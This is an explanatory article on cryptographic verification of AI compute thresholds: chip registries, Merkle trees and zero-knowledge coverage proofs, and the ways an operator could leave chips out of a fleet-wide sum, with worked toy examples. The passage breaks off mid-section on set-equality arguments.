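# Proving that a compute threshold claim covers every registered AI chip in a fleet

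## What does a fleet-wide compute claim assert, and how can chips be left out of it?

Compute, in AI policy, means the amount of arithmetic that goes into training or running an AI system. Regulators and researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Leading AI models are trained and run on specialised chips in data centres, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three reasons why governments have taken an interest in compute: large amounts of it need visible buildings and power, states can restrict the sale of the chips, and regulators can quantify it. Several laws and treaty proposals therefore set a threshold, a quantity of compute above which duties or prohibitions begin.

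A compute threshold is of little use unless someone can check compliance with it. The chips' operator could give its full usage records to the regulator (a national authority or a treaty body, for example), but those records would also show when the operator trains its models and on what scale, which companies and states would rather keep private. Cryptography can avoid this disclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that keep trustworthy records of their own work, and a method of combining those records into a single statement, such as that a total stayed below some limit, without disclosing the total.

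A fleet-wide compute claim can leave out the busiest chips even if every number in the sum is genuine and the addition is correct. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that an operator can report selectively unless a regulator knows which devices a report includes. A coverage proof addresses this by proving that every chip on an agreed list contributed exactly one valid reading to the sum.

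### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string, commonly 256 bits, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same string. If an operator hashes the list of its 100,000 chips, gives the regulator the 32-byte result, and later alters one serial number, the list no longer matches the hash.

In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip generates a pair of digital signature keys, one private and one public. The verifier receives the public key before any measurement, and the chip signs its usage measurements with the private key. The regulator can then confirm that a reading of, say, 1.3 × 10^21 operations came from that chip and that nobody changed it on the way.

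A commitment is a published string that fixes a number without revealing it. An operator can commit to a chip's reading by hashing it together with a long random number. If the operator hashed the reading alone, the regulator could hash every plausible reading until one matched. Cryptocurrency exchanges have also used commitments. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) explains that in Provisions, a scheme for showing that an exchange can repay its customers, the exchange publishes a commitment to each customer's balance.

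A Merkle tree hashes a long list so that anyone can check one entry without seeing the others. The list-keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. For 100,000 chips this takes 17 rounds of pairing. A membership proof for one chip consists of the 17 neighbouring hashes on the path from its entry to the root, about half a kilobyte of data. The regulator combines these with the chip's entry to recompute the root and checks that it matches the list-keeper's. A match shows that this chip is on the list, but not whether any other chip is.

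A zero-knowledge proof is a string that lets one party convince another that a precisely stated relation holds, without revealing the underlying data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, though producing it takes far more computation. For a chip fleet, the individual readings and their signatures would stay hidden, while the limit, the dates and the Merkle root would be public.

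*Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) lists three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. An honest prover can always produce a valid proof of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover cannot produce one for a false statement without breaking the underlying cryptography (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Soundness covers only the exact statement being proved. For example, any operator with one idle chip can truthfully prove that it "holds validly signed readings that add up to at most 10^26 operations" by using that chip's reading and leaving out the others.

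### The exact claim

A useful statement has to name the chips. Let the registry be the list of chips that must be counted, with one entry per chip tying the chip to its public key, and let the registry root be the Merkle root of that list. Each chip has a counter that only goes up, and a counter reading is a number, signed by the chip, that states how much computation the chip has done up to a given time. A chip's usage for a reporting period is its reading at the end of the period minus its reading at the start. Write u₁ for the usage of the first chip in the registry, u₂ for the second, and so on to uₙ for the last. The threshold claim is then

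u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ L

where L is the limit. A regulator who accepts this inequality is accepting several separate facts: that each reading carries the right chip's signature, that the readings date from the start and end of the period, that the addition is right, and that the sum runs over the whole registry with no chip missing or repeated. The first three concern readings that the operator has put forward. The fourth concerns readings that it may have held back, and no amount of checking the submitted ones will settle it.

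The word "operation" also needs a fixed meaning. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, list peak speeds for Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, that range from 19.5 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose cores to 624 trillion in 8-bit integer arithmetic, a factor of 32. A limit that does not specify which operations count, and at what weight, gives the operator considerable leeway even without hiding anything.

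The example used throughout is an operator with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, about three times the A100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The reporting period is 30 days and the limit is 10^26 operations, with all operations counted in a single agreed unit.

Thirty days contain 30 × 86,400 = 2,592,000 seconds, so one chip running at full speed performs 2.592 × 10^21 operations in that period, and the whole fleet can perform at most 2.592 × 10^26. The fleet actually performed 1.1 × 10^26, which is about 42% of its capacity and 10^25 operations over the threshold.

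To make the claim appear true, the operator must remove at least 10^25 operations from the sum. Dropping one chip removes at most 2.592 × 10^21 operations, the usage of a chip that never paused. Since 10^25 ÷ (2.592 × 10^21) ≈ 3,858.02, the operator must omit at least 3,859 chips. Omitting 3,858 such chips would leave the sum about 6 × 10^19 operations over the limit. Omitting one more would lower it to 9.9997 × 10^25, and the claim would pass.

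So the minimum number of chips the operator must leave out is less than 4% of the fleet. If the work was spread evenly, each chip did 1.1 × 10^21 operations and the operator would have to leave out 9,091 of them. An operator planning to cheat would concentrate its work on the chips it meant to leave out.

### Why omission pays

A fleet-wide compute claim sets an upper bound on the fleet's total usage. Usage cannot be negative, so each chip the operator leaves out lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Omitting chips can therefore make a false claim look true, while leaving any true claim intact.

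A lower-bound claim reverses the incentive to leave chips out. Suppose a cloud company has promised a government at least 10^26 operations and must prove it delivered them. Omitting a chip would reduce the total it could prove, so the regulator could rely on the company's self-interest to make the list complete. The regulator would instead need to guard against an inflated total, for instance from counting the same chip twice.

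Cryptocurrency exchanges have dealt with both kinds of claim for over a decade. To show that it is solvent, an exchange must show that its reserves are at least as large as its debts to customers. Omission does no harm on the reserves side, because leaving out assets can't make the reserves look larger. The protocol in *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* proves that the prover controls one unspent amount above a stated value, regardless of what else the prover owns. The risk with reserves, according to *LPOR* (2026), is that an exchange borrows assets for the check and then returns them. On the debts side, the exchange wants the total to look small, so the danger is omission, as it is for a chip fleet. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024), a custodian can exclude accounts from the Merkle tree of its liabilities, understate what it owes,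 and still produce a mathematically valid proof.

*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) describes a design by Maxwell and Todd that partly solves the problem of omitted customers at exchanges. Each customer can ask for a proof that the tree of balances includes theirs, and an exchange that has left the customer out cannot supply one. The design depends on customers who want their money back and will complain. It does not carry over to chips, because a chip has no owner other than the operator, or at least none with a reason to object when its work goes uncounted. Someone other than the operator therefore has to hold the list of registered chips.

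### Ways for a chip to escape the sum

The simplest way for an operator to leave out a registered chip is to omit its reading, even though the chip ran and signed one. In the example, the operator submits 96,141 readings instead of 100,000, so a regulator who can see the number of readings will notice. If a zero-knowledge proof hides that number or doesn't include it, the regulator loses this check.

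An operator can hide a busy chip's usage by dropping its reading and entering another chip's reading twice. The sum still has 100,000 terms, each with a valid signature from a registered chip, but each swap lowers the total by the difference between the two chips' usage. A single chip that stood idle all month could appear 3,860 times, replacing 3,859 chips that ran at full speed. If the only chips available for duplication had run at half speed, the operator would need 7,717 swaps. A coverage proof therefore has to show that each registered chip is counted exactly once, which is a stronger condition than having 100,000 valid readings.

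A chip's readings can also cover only part of the period. The chip may have joined the fleet on the tenth day or left on the twentieth, and then somebody must account for the remaining days. Or it may have been there throughout, but the operator submits a closing reading from a few days before the end. This second method is easy because the operator need not single out any chips. If the example fleet worked at an even pace and every closing reading were three days old, the sum would be 27/30 of the true figure, or 9.9 × 10^25, which is under the limit even though all 100,000 chips were counted exactly once. Signed readings therefore need trustworthy dates, and the registry needs to record when each chip entered and left.

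Finally, a chip may never have been registered. Suppose the registry holds 96,141 chips and the operator runs another 3,859 at full capacity in an undeclared building. The coverage proof for the 96,141 is valid, but the claim is still false as a description of what the operator did. This is a practical concern, since Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner. Finding unregistered chips requires physical and commercial investigation, because a proof about a list covers only the chips on it.

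A silent chip is a registered chip that has no valid reading for the period, whether because it broke down or for any other reason. From outside, it looks the same as a chip whose reading the operator has chosen to suppress.

### Fleet totals and limits on single models

The thresholds now in law apply to models rather than fleets. The EU's AI Act, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 operations. That total includes training done at any place or time. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that compute spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning counts as well as the main training run. If a model is distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate it), the larger model's compute also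 counts, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The American threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also applied per model. The order had a second test for computing clusters, which was 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. The example fleet would be exactly at that speed if it formed one cluster. Checking a speed limit requires only a list of chips and their ratings, while checking a limit on total operations requires a record of what the chips did.

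A fleet total puts only a loose limit on the compute used for any one model. If the example operator truly stayed under 10^26 operations for the month, then no model received more than that from those chips in that month. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites a figure of about 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so two models of that size would fit within the limit. A compliant total also wouldn't show that any given model stayed below the EU's 10^25 threshold, since the fleet at full speed performs that many operations in about 28 hours.

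Time and ownership weaken the inference further. An operator could spend 9 × 10^25 operations on the same model in each of three consecutive months, stay within the limit each month, and finish with a model trained on 2.7 × 10^26. It could also do part of the training on another company's chips. Conversely, a fleet that exceeds its limit may have been used only to answer many users' questions, without training any large model.

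A fleet total is more robust than per-model accounting in one respect. Per-model accounting requires someone to decide which operations belong to which model, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an operator could abuse this by splitting one workload so that it looks like several. Splitting doesn't change the fleet total, because the counters add up the same whatever the operator calls the jobs. Petrie and colleagues do envisage the stronger claim that no model above a given size has ever been trained on a particular set of chips, but their design relies on a second, tamper-proof processor beside each chip that can see the data and instructions passing in and out. A usage counter alone can support that claim only if all the operations the chips have ever performed add up to less than the per-model threshold, and the example fleet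 would reach 10^25 operations in under three days of ordinary work.

### Chip metering in 2026

All of this assumes a counter that the operator cannot falsify, and no such counter is on the market. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, report that current commercial GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have no sealed usage log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters that do exist. Kimpson and colleagues likewise write that the tamper-resistant readouts and verified monitoring firmware that counter-based schemes need "do not yet exist". If the host falsifies a reading before the chip signs it, the reading will still pass every check on signatures, dates and completeness.

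The H100 counts operations. Ansari explains that its designers added the counters for debugging, and that software can access them through the chip's firmware. He describes three ways to improve on them. Engineers could adapt the existing counters, which is the cheapest option and, in his view, the weakest against a determined cheat. They could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each tracking a usage allowance, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Or they could enclose the chip with a separate guarantee processor, the design that Petrie and colleagues favour. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties between states that do not trust each other. He rates on-chip metering overall as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks working prototypes.

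He also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cycle for verification-grade chips at six to ten years. On either estimate, a whole fleet of metered chips is unlikely before the early 2030s. Their paper gives the long cycle as a reason to pursue an alternative, which they think could reach a proof of concept in about three years. It would check a declared training run using zero-knowledge proofs and taps on the network cables, but would not show what the developer's other chips were doing.

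Compute thresholds rely on what companies report about themselves. EU rules require a provider to tell the Commission within two weeks if a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have not set up any independent technical way to check whether a reported compute figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs.

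## What must a chip registry contain before its root can be used?

To check self-reported figures, a regulator needs a registry to compare them with, even after trustworthy counters exist. Once the regulator has accepted a registry's root, it may check proofs against that root without looking at the entries again. A false claim can then pass the check if an entry is badly defined or the root is ambiguous.

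### The fields of an entry

A coverage proof needs four facts about each chip: an identifier, the chip's type, the date it entered the fleet, and its status.

Each chip's identifier in the registry should be its public key or a hash of that key. A serial number on the casing helps an inspector, but the proof has to tie each signed reading to one entry, and only the key does that. This works as long as exactly one chip has the matching private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats extraction of the private key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. Usage readings have the same weakness, since an operator who extracts a busy chip's key can sign any reading. Ansari points to one possible defence, the physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on random variations in the silicon and is therefore hard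 to copy. Its security and feasibility still need research.

The registry must record each chip's type because fleets mix chip models, and the type determines how to convert a chip's count into the agreed unit. Some proposals already use a common measure. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban concentrations of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025).

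The registry must fix each chip's type, because an operator that could choose the type when it wrote the proof could relabel its busiest chips. If operations on another chip model counted for half as much because that model works at lower precision, relabelling 7,717 chips that ran at full speed would bring the example fleet's total under the limit, even with every chip counted. A fixed type also gives the regulator a ceiling to check against, since no chip can do more in a period than its rated speed allows.

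The date of entry shows whether a chip's opening reading should come from the first day of the period or from the day the chip joined. An operator that recorded its own dates could give chips late entry dates. Each chip running at full speed and dated ten days late would hide 8.64 × 10^20 operations, so 11,575 of them would hide enough to pass the threshold. The registry's keeper should therefore date each entry on receipt.

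The status field shows whether a chip is in service, retired or with another operator. When a chip leaves the fleet, the keeper changes only its status and never deletes its entry. If the keeper deleted entries, nobody could tell an honest deletion from the removal of a chip the operator wanted to hide.

A registry of 100,000 entries takes up 3.9 megabytes, with 32 bytes per entry for the key, 2 for the type, 4 for the date and 1 for the status. Anyone who holds the full list can recompute its root with 199,999 hashes, in about a second on an ordinary laptop.

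### A four-chip registry by hand

Real registries would use a hash function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses two simplified rules instead. Each entry becomes a five-digit number, with two digits for the identifier followed by one each for the type, month of entry and status (1 for in service). The toy hash of an entry is the remainder after dividing that number by 97.

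| Identifier | Type | Month | Status | Entry | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12131 | 6 |
| 35 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 35131 | 17 |
| 58 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 58251 | 51 |
| 81 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 81161 | 69 |

The hash of a pair is twice the left number plus three times the right number, again reduced to the remainder after dividing by 97. The first two chips give 2 × 6 + 3 × 17 = 63. The last two give 2 × 51 + 3 × 69 = 309, which leaves 18. Combining 63 and 18 gives 2 × 63 + 3 × 18 = 180, which leaves 83, the registry root.

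If someone changes chip 58 from type 2 to type 1, its entry becomes 58151 and its hash becomes 48. The hash of the right-hand pair then becomes 12 and the root becomes 65, so a regulator who had written down the original root, 83, would notice.

The membership proof for chip 58 is the numbers 69 and 63. The regulator hashes the entry to get 51, combines 51 with 69 to get 18, then combines 63 with 18 to get 83.

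With rules this simple, anyone can find another list with root 83 in a few minutes. SHA-256 removes that danger, but not ambiguity in how the tree is built.

### Two lists with one root

Each Bitcoin block carries a Merkle root of its transactions, but the software that built those trees could give two different lists the same root. When a row of the tree had an odd number of hashes, the software paired the last one with a copy of itself. Voight (2012) explained in *Full Disclosure* that the three-item list [a, b, c] therefore had the same root as the four-item list [a, b, c, c]. Any list whose length is not a power of two shares its root with a longer list in this way. For instance, a list of six items has the same root as a list of eight that repeats the fifth and sixth.

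An attacker could repeat some of the transactions in a valid block without changing its hash, then send the altered block to another computer on the network. That computer would store the altered block and reject it as invalid, but would never request the valid one because it already had a block with that hash. Voight wrote that this could leave an unpatched installation permanently stuck at its current block. He published the details once at least 80% of the network was protected. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2012-2459.

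Gavin Andresen, a Bitcoin developer, fixed the flaw by making the software reject blocks with duplicate transactions before storing them. Bitcoin still builds the tree in the same unusual way, and the file *merkle.cpp* in Bitcoin Core's current source code opens with a warning about it for anyone designing a new system.

In a chip registry, the same flaw would let an operator pad its list. Repeating a chip can only raise the sum, but it helps the operator if the regulator relies on the number of entries. Suppose sales records show that an operator bought 131,072 chips, but it registers only 98,304, leaving out 32,768 busy ones. Since 98,304 is three times 32,768, Bitcoin's method would give this list the same root as a list of 131,072 entries in which the last 32,768 chips appear twice. The number of entries would match the sales records, although a quarter of the chips were missing.

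The registry's entries should be sorted by identifier, with each identifier strictly greater than the one before, so that no identifier can appear twice. Checking this for the example fleet takes 99,999 comparisons between neighbours, and the check works even if a dishonest list-keeper adds duplicates. It cannot detect a chip that has two keys, because the two entries have different identifiers.

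A second ambiguity arises if the tree hashes entries and pairs in the same way. In a list of four entries, A, B, C and D, joining the hashes of A and B makes a 64-byte string, as does joining the hashes of C and D. A list whose only entries are those two strings has the same root as the original list. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) describes how an attacker could use this ambiguity to make a lightweight Bitcoin wallet accept a fake transaction as part of a block. The attacker places a genuine 64-byte transaction in the block, built so that its second half equals the fake transaction's hash. The wallet then follows a path through the genuine transaction as if it were a pair of hashes. The paper estimates that the attack's main computation takes about 2^81 hash attempts and cites other analyses that put it at 2^72 and 2^60. A secure tree should require 2^128.

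This attack could be much easier if registry entries were 64 bytes long. If the operator controlled a free 32-byte field in a registered chip's entry, it could fill that field with the hash of an invented chip's entry. The operator would hold the invented chip's key, so it could sign an idle reading for that chip, present a membership proof one level longer than normal, and use the reading in place of a busy chip's.

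Two measures close this gap. The first is to put a different byte in front of the data for each kind of hash. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses a zero byte for entries and a one byte for pairs, so the hash of an entry cannot be mistaken for the hash of a pair. The second is to publish the number of entries with the root. The paper's method splits any list at the largest power of two below its length (100,000 becomes 65,536 and 34,464) and never copies an entry to fill out the tree. Each length therefore has exactly one tree shape, and a verifier who knows the length knows how long each path must be. Most paths in the example fleet's tree have 17 hashes, while those of the last 32 chips have 10.

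The registry's format should include these rules from the start, rather than leaving them to whichever program reads the list. Bitcoin's software was protected against a related attack almost by accident, because it ran the same check twice. According to the 2019 note, the developers removed the second check as redundant in version 0.13.0. That exposed three releases to the attack before they restored the check.

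### When to fix the root, and who should see it

If the operator hands over the registry with its readings at the end of the month, it already knows which chips were busy. It can write a registry of 96,141 chips that leaves out some of the busy ones, prove that every listed chip contributed exactly once, and pass. To prevent this, the registry's keeper has to publish the root and the number of entries before the reporting period begins.

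An early root protects against an operator that exceeds the limit unexpectedly and then wants to hide it, but not against one that controls the list and plans ahead.

Fleets also grow during a reporting period, so the registry has to accept new entries. Adding entries does not remove any registered chip from coverage, but deleting or editing entries can. The regulator therefore needs evidence that each new version of the registry contains every entry from the previous one, unchanged.

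Web browsers face a similar problem. A browser uses certificates issued by certification authorities to confirm that it has reached, for example, a bank's real site, and a certificate issued to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as the bank. RFC 9162, an experimental specification by Laurie and colleagues, describes public logs of certificates, built as Merkle trees, to which new entries can only be added at the end. The specification covers only web certificates, but Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism could log any binary data.

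The log's operator periodically signs a statement, called a signed tree head, that contains the time, the number of entries and the root. Anyone with two of these statements can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the older list is the beginning of the newer one. In the four-chip registry, suppose two chips join in July, with entries 90271 and 93271. Their toy hashes are 61 and 54, which combine to 90. The new root is 2 × 83 + 3 × 90 = 436, which leaves 48. The consistency proof is the single number 90. A regulator who kept the old root, 83, combines it with 90 and gets the new root, 48, which confirms that the first four entries are unchanged. For a list of 100,000 chips, the proof has at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

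A consistency proof does not help if different people see different lists. Suppose the registry's keeper colludes with the operator and signs two versions. A chip manufacturer checks the version with 100,000 entries and finds every chip it sold. The regulator receives a version with 96,141 entries and accepts a coverage proof for it. Both versions can grow consistently for years, and each party's checks will succeed.

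Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show different lists to different users, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Users can detect the deception by comparing their signed tree heads, a technique known as gossip, which the specification leaves undefined. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove misconduct, as does the keeper's failure to connect two heads of different lengths with a consistency proof. To avoid detection, a keeper that has shown two groups different lists must prevent them from ever comparing heads.

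Comparing heads should be easier for a chip registry than for website certificate logs, because the registry would serve a few regulators, treaty partners and manufacturers rather than huge numbers of browsers. These parties could compare heads at the start of every period, or the keeper could print the root and the entry count in an official gazette.

Certificate logs also issue receipts, which are signed promises to include an accepted certificate within a fixed delay. If a chip registry did the same, a manufacturer with a receipt for each chip could later demand a membership proof, and a keeper who could not supply one would have broken a signed promise. A new entry can stay hidden for longer than the delay, because the log may also serve a tree head as old as the delay itself. Laurie and colleagues say that a wrongly issued certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay before anyone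 can audit it. With a one-day delay, a chip could work for up to two days before it appeared in the registry, long enough for 1.728 × 10^20 operations.

An append-only log and a sorted list cannot be the same tree, because the log keeps entries in order of arrival, while checking for duplicates requires them in order of identifier. Public keys are effectively random, so a new chip usually belongs in the middle of the sorted list, and inserting it there moves every later entry. The two July chips avoided this problem only because their identifiers were the highest. A registry can keep both. The log would record events such as a new chip or a retirement as they happen, and the keeper would build a sorted list from it at the start and end of each period. Anyone with the full log can rebuild the sorted list and confirm its root.

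### Proving that a chip is absent

A membership proof shows that a chip is on the list, but a regulator sometimes needs to show that a chip is not on it. An ordinary sorted tree can do this. To prove that identifier 40 is missing from the four-chip registry, the keeper shows the entries for 35 and 58, with membership proofs that place them in neighbouring positions, so no entry can lie between them. This works only if the verifier already knows that the whole list is sorted, since a keeper could hide chip 40 elsewhere in an unsorted list. The proof also reveals two other chips' entries.

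A sparse Merkle tree has a fixed place for every possible identifier. With 256-bit identifiers, there are 2^256 places, nearly all of them empty. Nobody has to store the empty places, because all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, which anyone can compute once and reuse. To prove that a chip is absent, the keeper shows that the chip's place is empty. Each identifier has only one place, so the tree rules out duplicates without sorting, and adding a chip changes only the hashes on the path from its place to the root.

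The drawback is that each path has 256 levels instead of 17. Most of the neighbouring hashes belong to empty branches, so the keeper can leave them out of the proof. With 100,000 chips, an average proof needs only about 17 real hashes, plus 32 bytes to mark their positions. The verifier still has to compute all 256 levels, which matters if a zero-knowledge proof must do the same for every chip in the fleet.

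Proofs of absence matter to someone who has the root but not the full list. An inspector from a treaty partner might find a chip in a data centre and want to know whether the host country's confidential registry includes it, or two regulators might want to confirm that a chip on one operator's list is missing from another's. A regulator with the full list can look a chip up instead, and a coverage proof doesn't need proofs of absence because it concerns only the chips on the list. The sorted tree is enough if checks for absence are rare, but the sparse tree is better if they are routine or the list changes daily.

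### Registry proposals in AI governance

Proposals for chip registries mostly aim to prevent smuggling and diversion, which shapes what the registries would contain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers, and that manufacturers add a physical identifier to each chip. It describes how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip as an open question. It also says tracking could be limited to certain chips, or to large volumes, to protect individuals' privacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tracking advanced chips from the factory to the data centre to destruction, using a digital or physical identifier.

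*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed entry format. Manufacturers would register each chip at production and give it a cryptographic identifier, either embedded in the hardware or linked to its firmware. A central database would hold each chip's serial number, ownership history, declared use, location and every transfer between organisations or across borders. A separate registry would collect production volumes, technical specifications and sales records from manufacturers.

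Much of this information would be useful for a coverage proof. An ownership history shows who was responsible for a chip on a given date, and the specifications give its type. Location and declared use help inspectors, but the proof does not need them, and they are the details an operator would most want to keep private. They could stay in the regulator's records, outside the entries the root covers.

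Al Ramiah and colleagues call for a tamper-proof central database and suggest a blockchain for the supply registry. They do not explain how anyone outside the body that runs the database could confirm that it is complete, or that two governments are looking at the same version. They also do not provide for a list of one operator's chips on a particular date, which a coverage proof must be run on. They leave the definition of a high-performance chip to a future working group, so it is still undecided which chips need an entry.

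Building such a registry looks easier than building trustworthy counters. Ansari rates registry systems as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. He adds that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023, so a registry could start with a small number of sites.

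## How does a proof show that every registered chip was counted exactly once?

Once the registry's root and entry count are public, the operator can state exactly what it has to prove. In the simplest case, all 100,000 chips were in service for the whole 30 days, and each signed one reading at the start and another at the end.

### The full statement

Four inputs are public: the registry root, the number of entries (100,000), the reporting period and the limit L (10^26 operations). The private inputs stay with the operator. For each chip they are its registry entry, its opening and closing readings, and its signatures on both. The operator proves that it holds private inputs satisfying five conditions:

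1. The 100,000 entries, hashed in the registry's fixed format, give the registry root.
2. Every reading has the right date and a valid signature from the key in its row.
3. Each chip's usage is its closing reading minus its opening reading, multiplied by the weight for its type, and is not negative.
4. The keys that signed the readings are the keys in the registry, and each appears exactly once.
5. The usages add up to at most L.

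Condition 4 is the coverage condition. Conditions 2 and 5 use standard components. For condition 2, the proof repeats the ordinary signature check for each reading. For condition 5, it shows that L minus the sum is a whole number within a limited range.

Proof systems do arithmetic in a finite field. In the simplest kind, whole numbers wrap around at a prime, so in a field of size 97, 60 + 50 is 13. The last clause of condition 3 is there because of this wrapping. In that field, a usage of 92 is the same as −5 and would cancel five units of real work. *Xiezhi*, Deng and Clark's solvency proof for cryptocurrency exchanges, prevents the same problem by requiring every customer balance to be a non-negative integer small enough that the total cannot wrap.

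The operator arranges the private inputs in a table and proves that certain equations hold throughout it. *VerfGraph* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for proving the answers to queries on private databases, describes the usual layout. Each row is one step of the calculation, and some equations apply within a row while others link a row to the next. For a chip fleet, each row would hold one chip's key, its readings and a running total. One equation would require each row's running total to equal the previous row's total plus the current row's usage.

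### Why a membership proof for each reading is not enough

An operator could replace conditions 1 and 4 with a similar-looking check, a membership proof for the chip behind each reading. This would show only that every chip in the sum is in the registry. The sum could still leave out registered chips, covering 96,141 of them or just one.

Deng and Clark use a sum of this kind on the asset side of their solvency proof, where omission is harmless. The exchange publishes a long list of public addresses, most of them belonging to other people. It commits to a hidden column that has a one for each address it claims and a zero for the rest, then adds up the balances of the claimed addresses. It may also put a zero against an address it owns. A chip operator could use the same kind of column to leave out its 3,859 busiest chips, so a proof of coverage must show that every row contains a one.

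Fixing the number of readings at 100,000 does not ensure that each chip is counted exactly once, because a membership proof does not show whether an earlier row used the same chip. An idle chip entered thousands of times would pass every check. *Atlas* (2026), a design for verifiable search, gives the general rule that containment is weaker than equality, because several queries may use the same table entry and other entries may go unused.

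### Walking the registry in order

The most direct construction processes the chips in the order of the registry and rebuilds the registry root along the way.

1. The operator fills row 1 of the table with the first registry entry and that chip's readings, row 2 with the second, and so on to row 100,000.
2. In each row, the proof checks the signatures against the key in the entry, works out the usage and adds it to the running total.
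3. The proof hashes the same entry as a leaf of the Merkle tree.
4. After the last row, the proof hashes the leaves in pairs up to the top and checks that the result equals the published registry root.

An operator that skips a chip or enters one twice gets different leaves and therefore a different root. In the earlier four-chip registry, the leaf hashes were 6, 17, 51 and 69, and the root was 83. If the operator replaces chip 58 with a second copy of chip 81, the leaves become 6, 17, 69 and 69, the right-hand pair gives 54, and the root becomes 94. With SHA-256 in place of the toy hash, the operator has no practical way to find another list with the right root.

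Steps 2 and 3 must read the key from the same cell of the table. If the program hashed keys from one column and checked signatures with keys from another, with no equation linking the columns, the operator could hash the true registry while adding up readings from any chips it chose. Both halves of the proof would then be correct even if the claim were false.

Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, already uses a similar proof. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* explains that the exchange stores customers' balances in an ordinary Merkle tree and proves in zero knowledge that the leaves add up to a total it has committed to. The paper describes several other exchanges' schemes as adaptations of Binance's. Binance writes the balances in the leaves, so it can enter zero for a customer who agrees to ignore the false entry. In a chip registry, the usage figures come from the chips'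 signed readings, not from the leaves.

### Increasing positions and a matching count

An operator that prefers membership proofs can get full coverage from them by adding two rules. The readings must appear in strictly increasing order of their chips' positions in the registry, and there must be exactly as many readings as entries. In a registry of 100,000 chips, the readings must then have 100,000 strictly increasing positions between 1 and 100,000, so each position appears exactly once.

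The proof must check both that the positions strictly increase and that there are as many of them as registered chips. In a registry of four, the list 1, 2, 3, 3 has the right length but repeats a position, while 1, 2, 3 increases but leaves out a chip. The proof must also take each position from the chip's membership proof, where the left and right turns on the path from leaf to root give the position in binary. If the operator could choose the positions, it could count one idle chip several times by numbering it 1, 2, 3 and so on.

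This shortcut needs more hashing than the ordered walk. Each chip needs about 18 hashes, one for its entry and 17 for its path, which makes about 1.8 million for the fleet, compared with 199,999 to rebuild the tree once. The comparisons add more work because field arithmetic has no built-in "greater than" operation. Ma and colleagues split each number into 8-bit pieces and look up each piece in a table, and they find that this takes substantially more work than checking that two lists of the same length match. If no chip may be missing, the proof can replace the comparisons with a simpler rule that row 1 must hold position 1, row 2 position 2, and so on.

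### Comparing products at a random point

Readings may arrive grouped by data centre, or in the order the chips signed them, rather than in registry order. A set-equality argument shows that two lists hold the same items, each the same number of times, regardless of order.

Electronic voting has long needed the same kind of proof. To hide who cast which vote, a server shuffles and re-encrypts the encrypted votes. Bayer and Groth (2012) point out that a malicious server could replace some or all of them with votes for its favoured candidate, and nobody could tell from the output. The server therefore has to prove that its output contains the same votes as its input. Similarly, an operator has to prove that the chips it counted are the registered chips, with none left out, added or repeated.

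The most common method turns each list into a polynomial. A registry with identifiers 3, 5, 8 and 12 becomes

(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 8)(X − 12).

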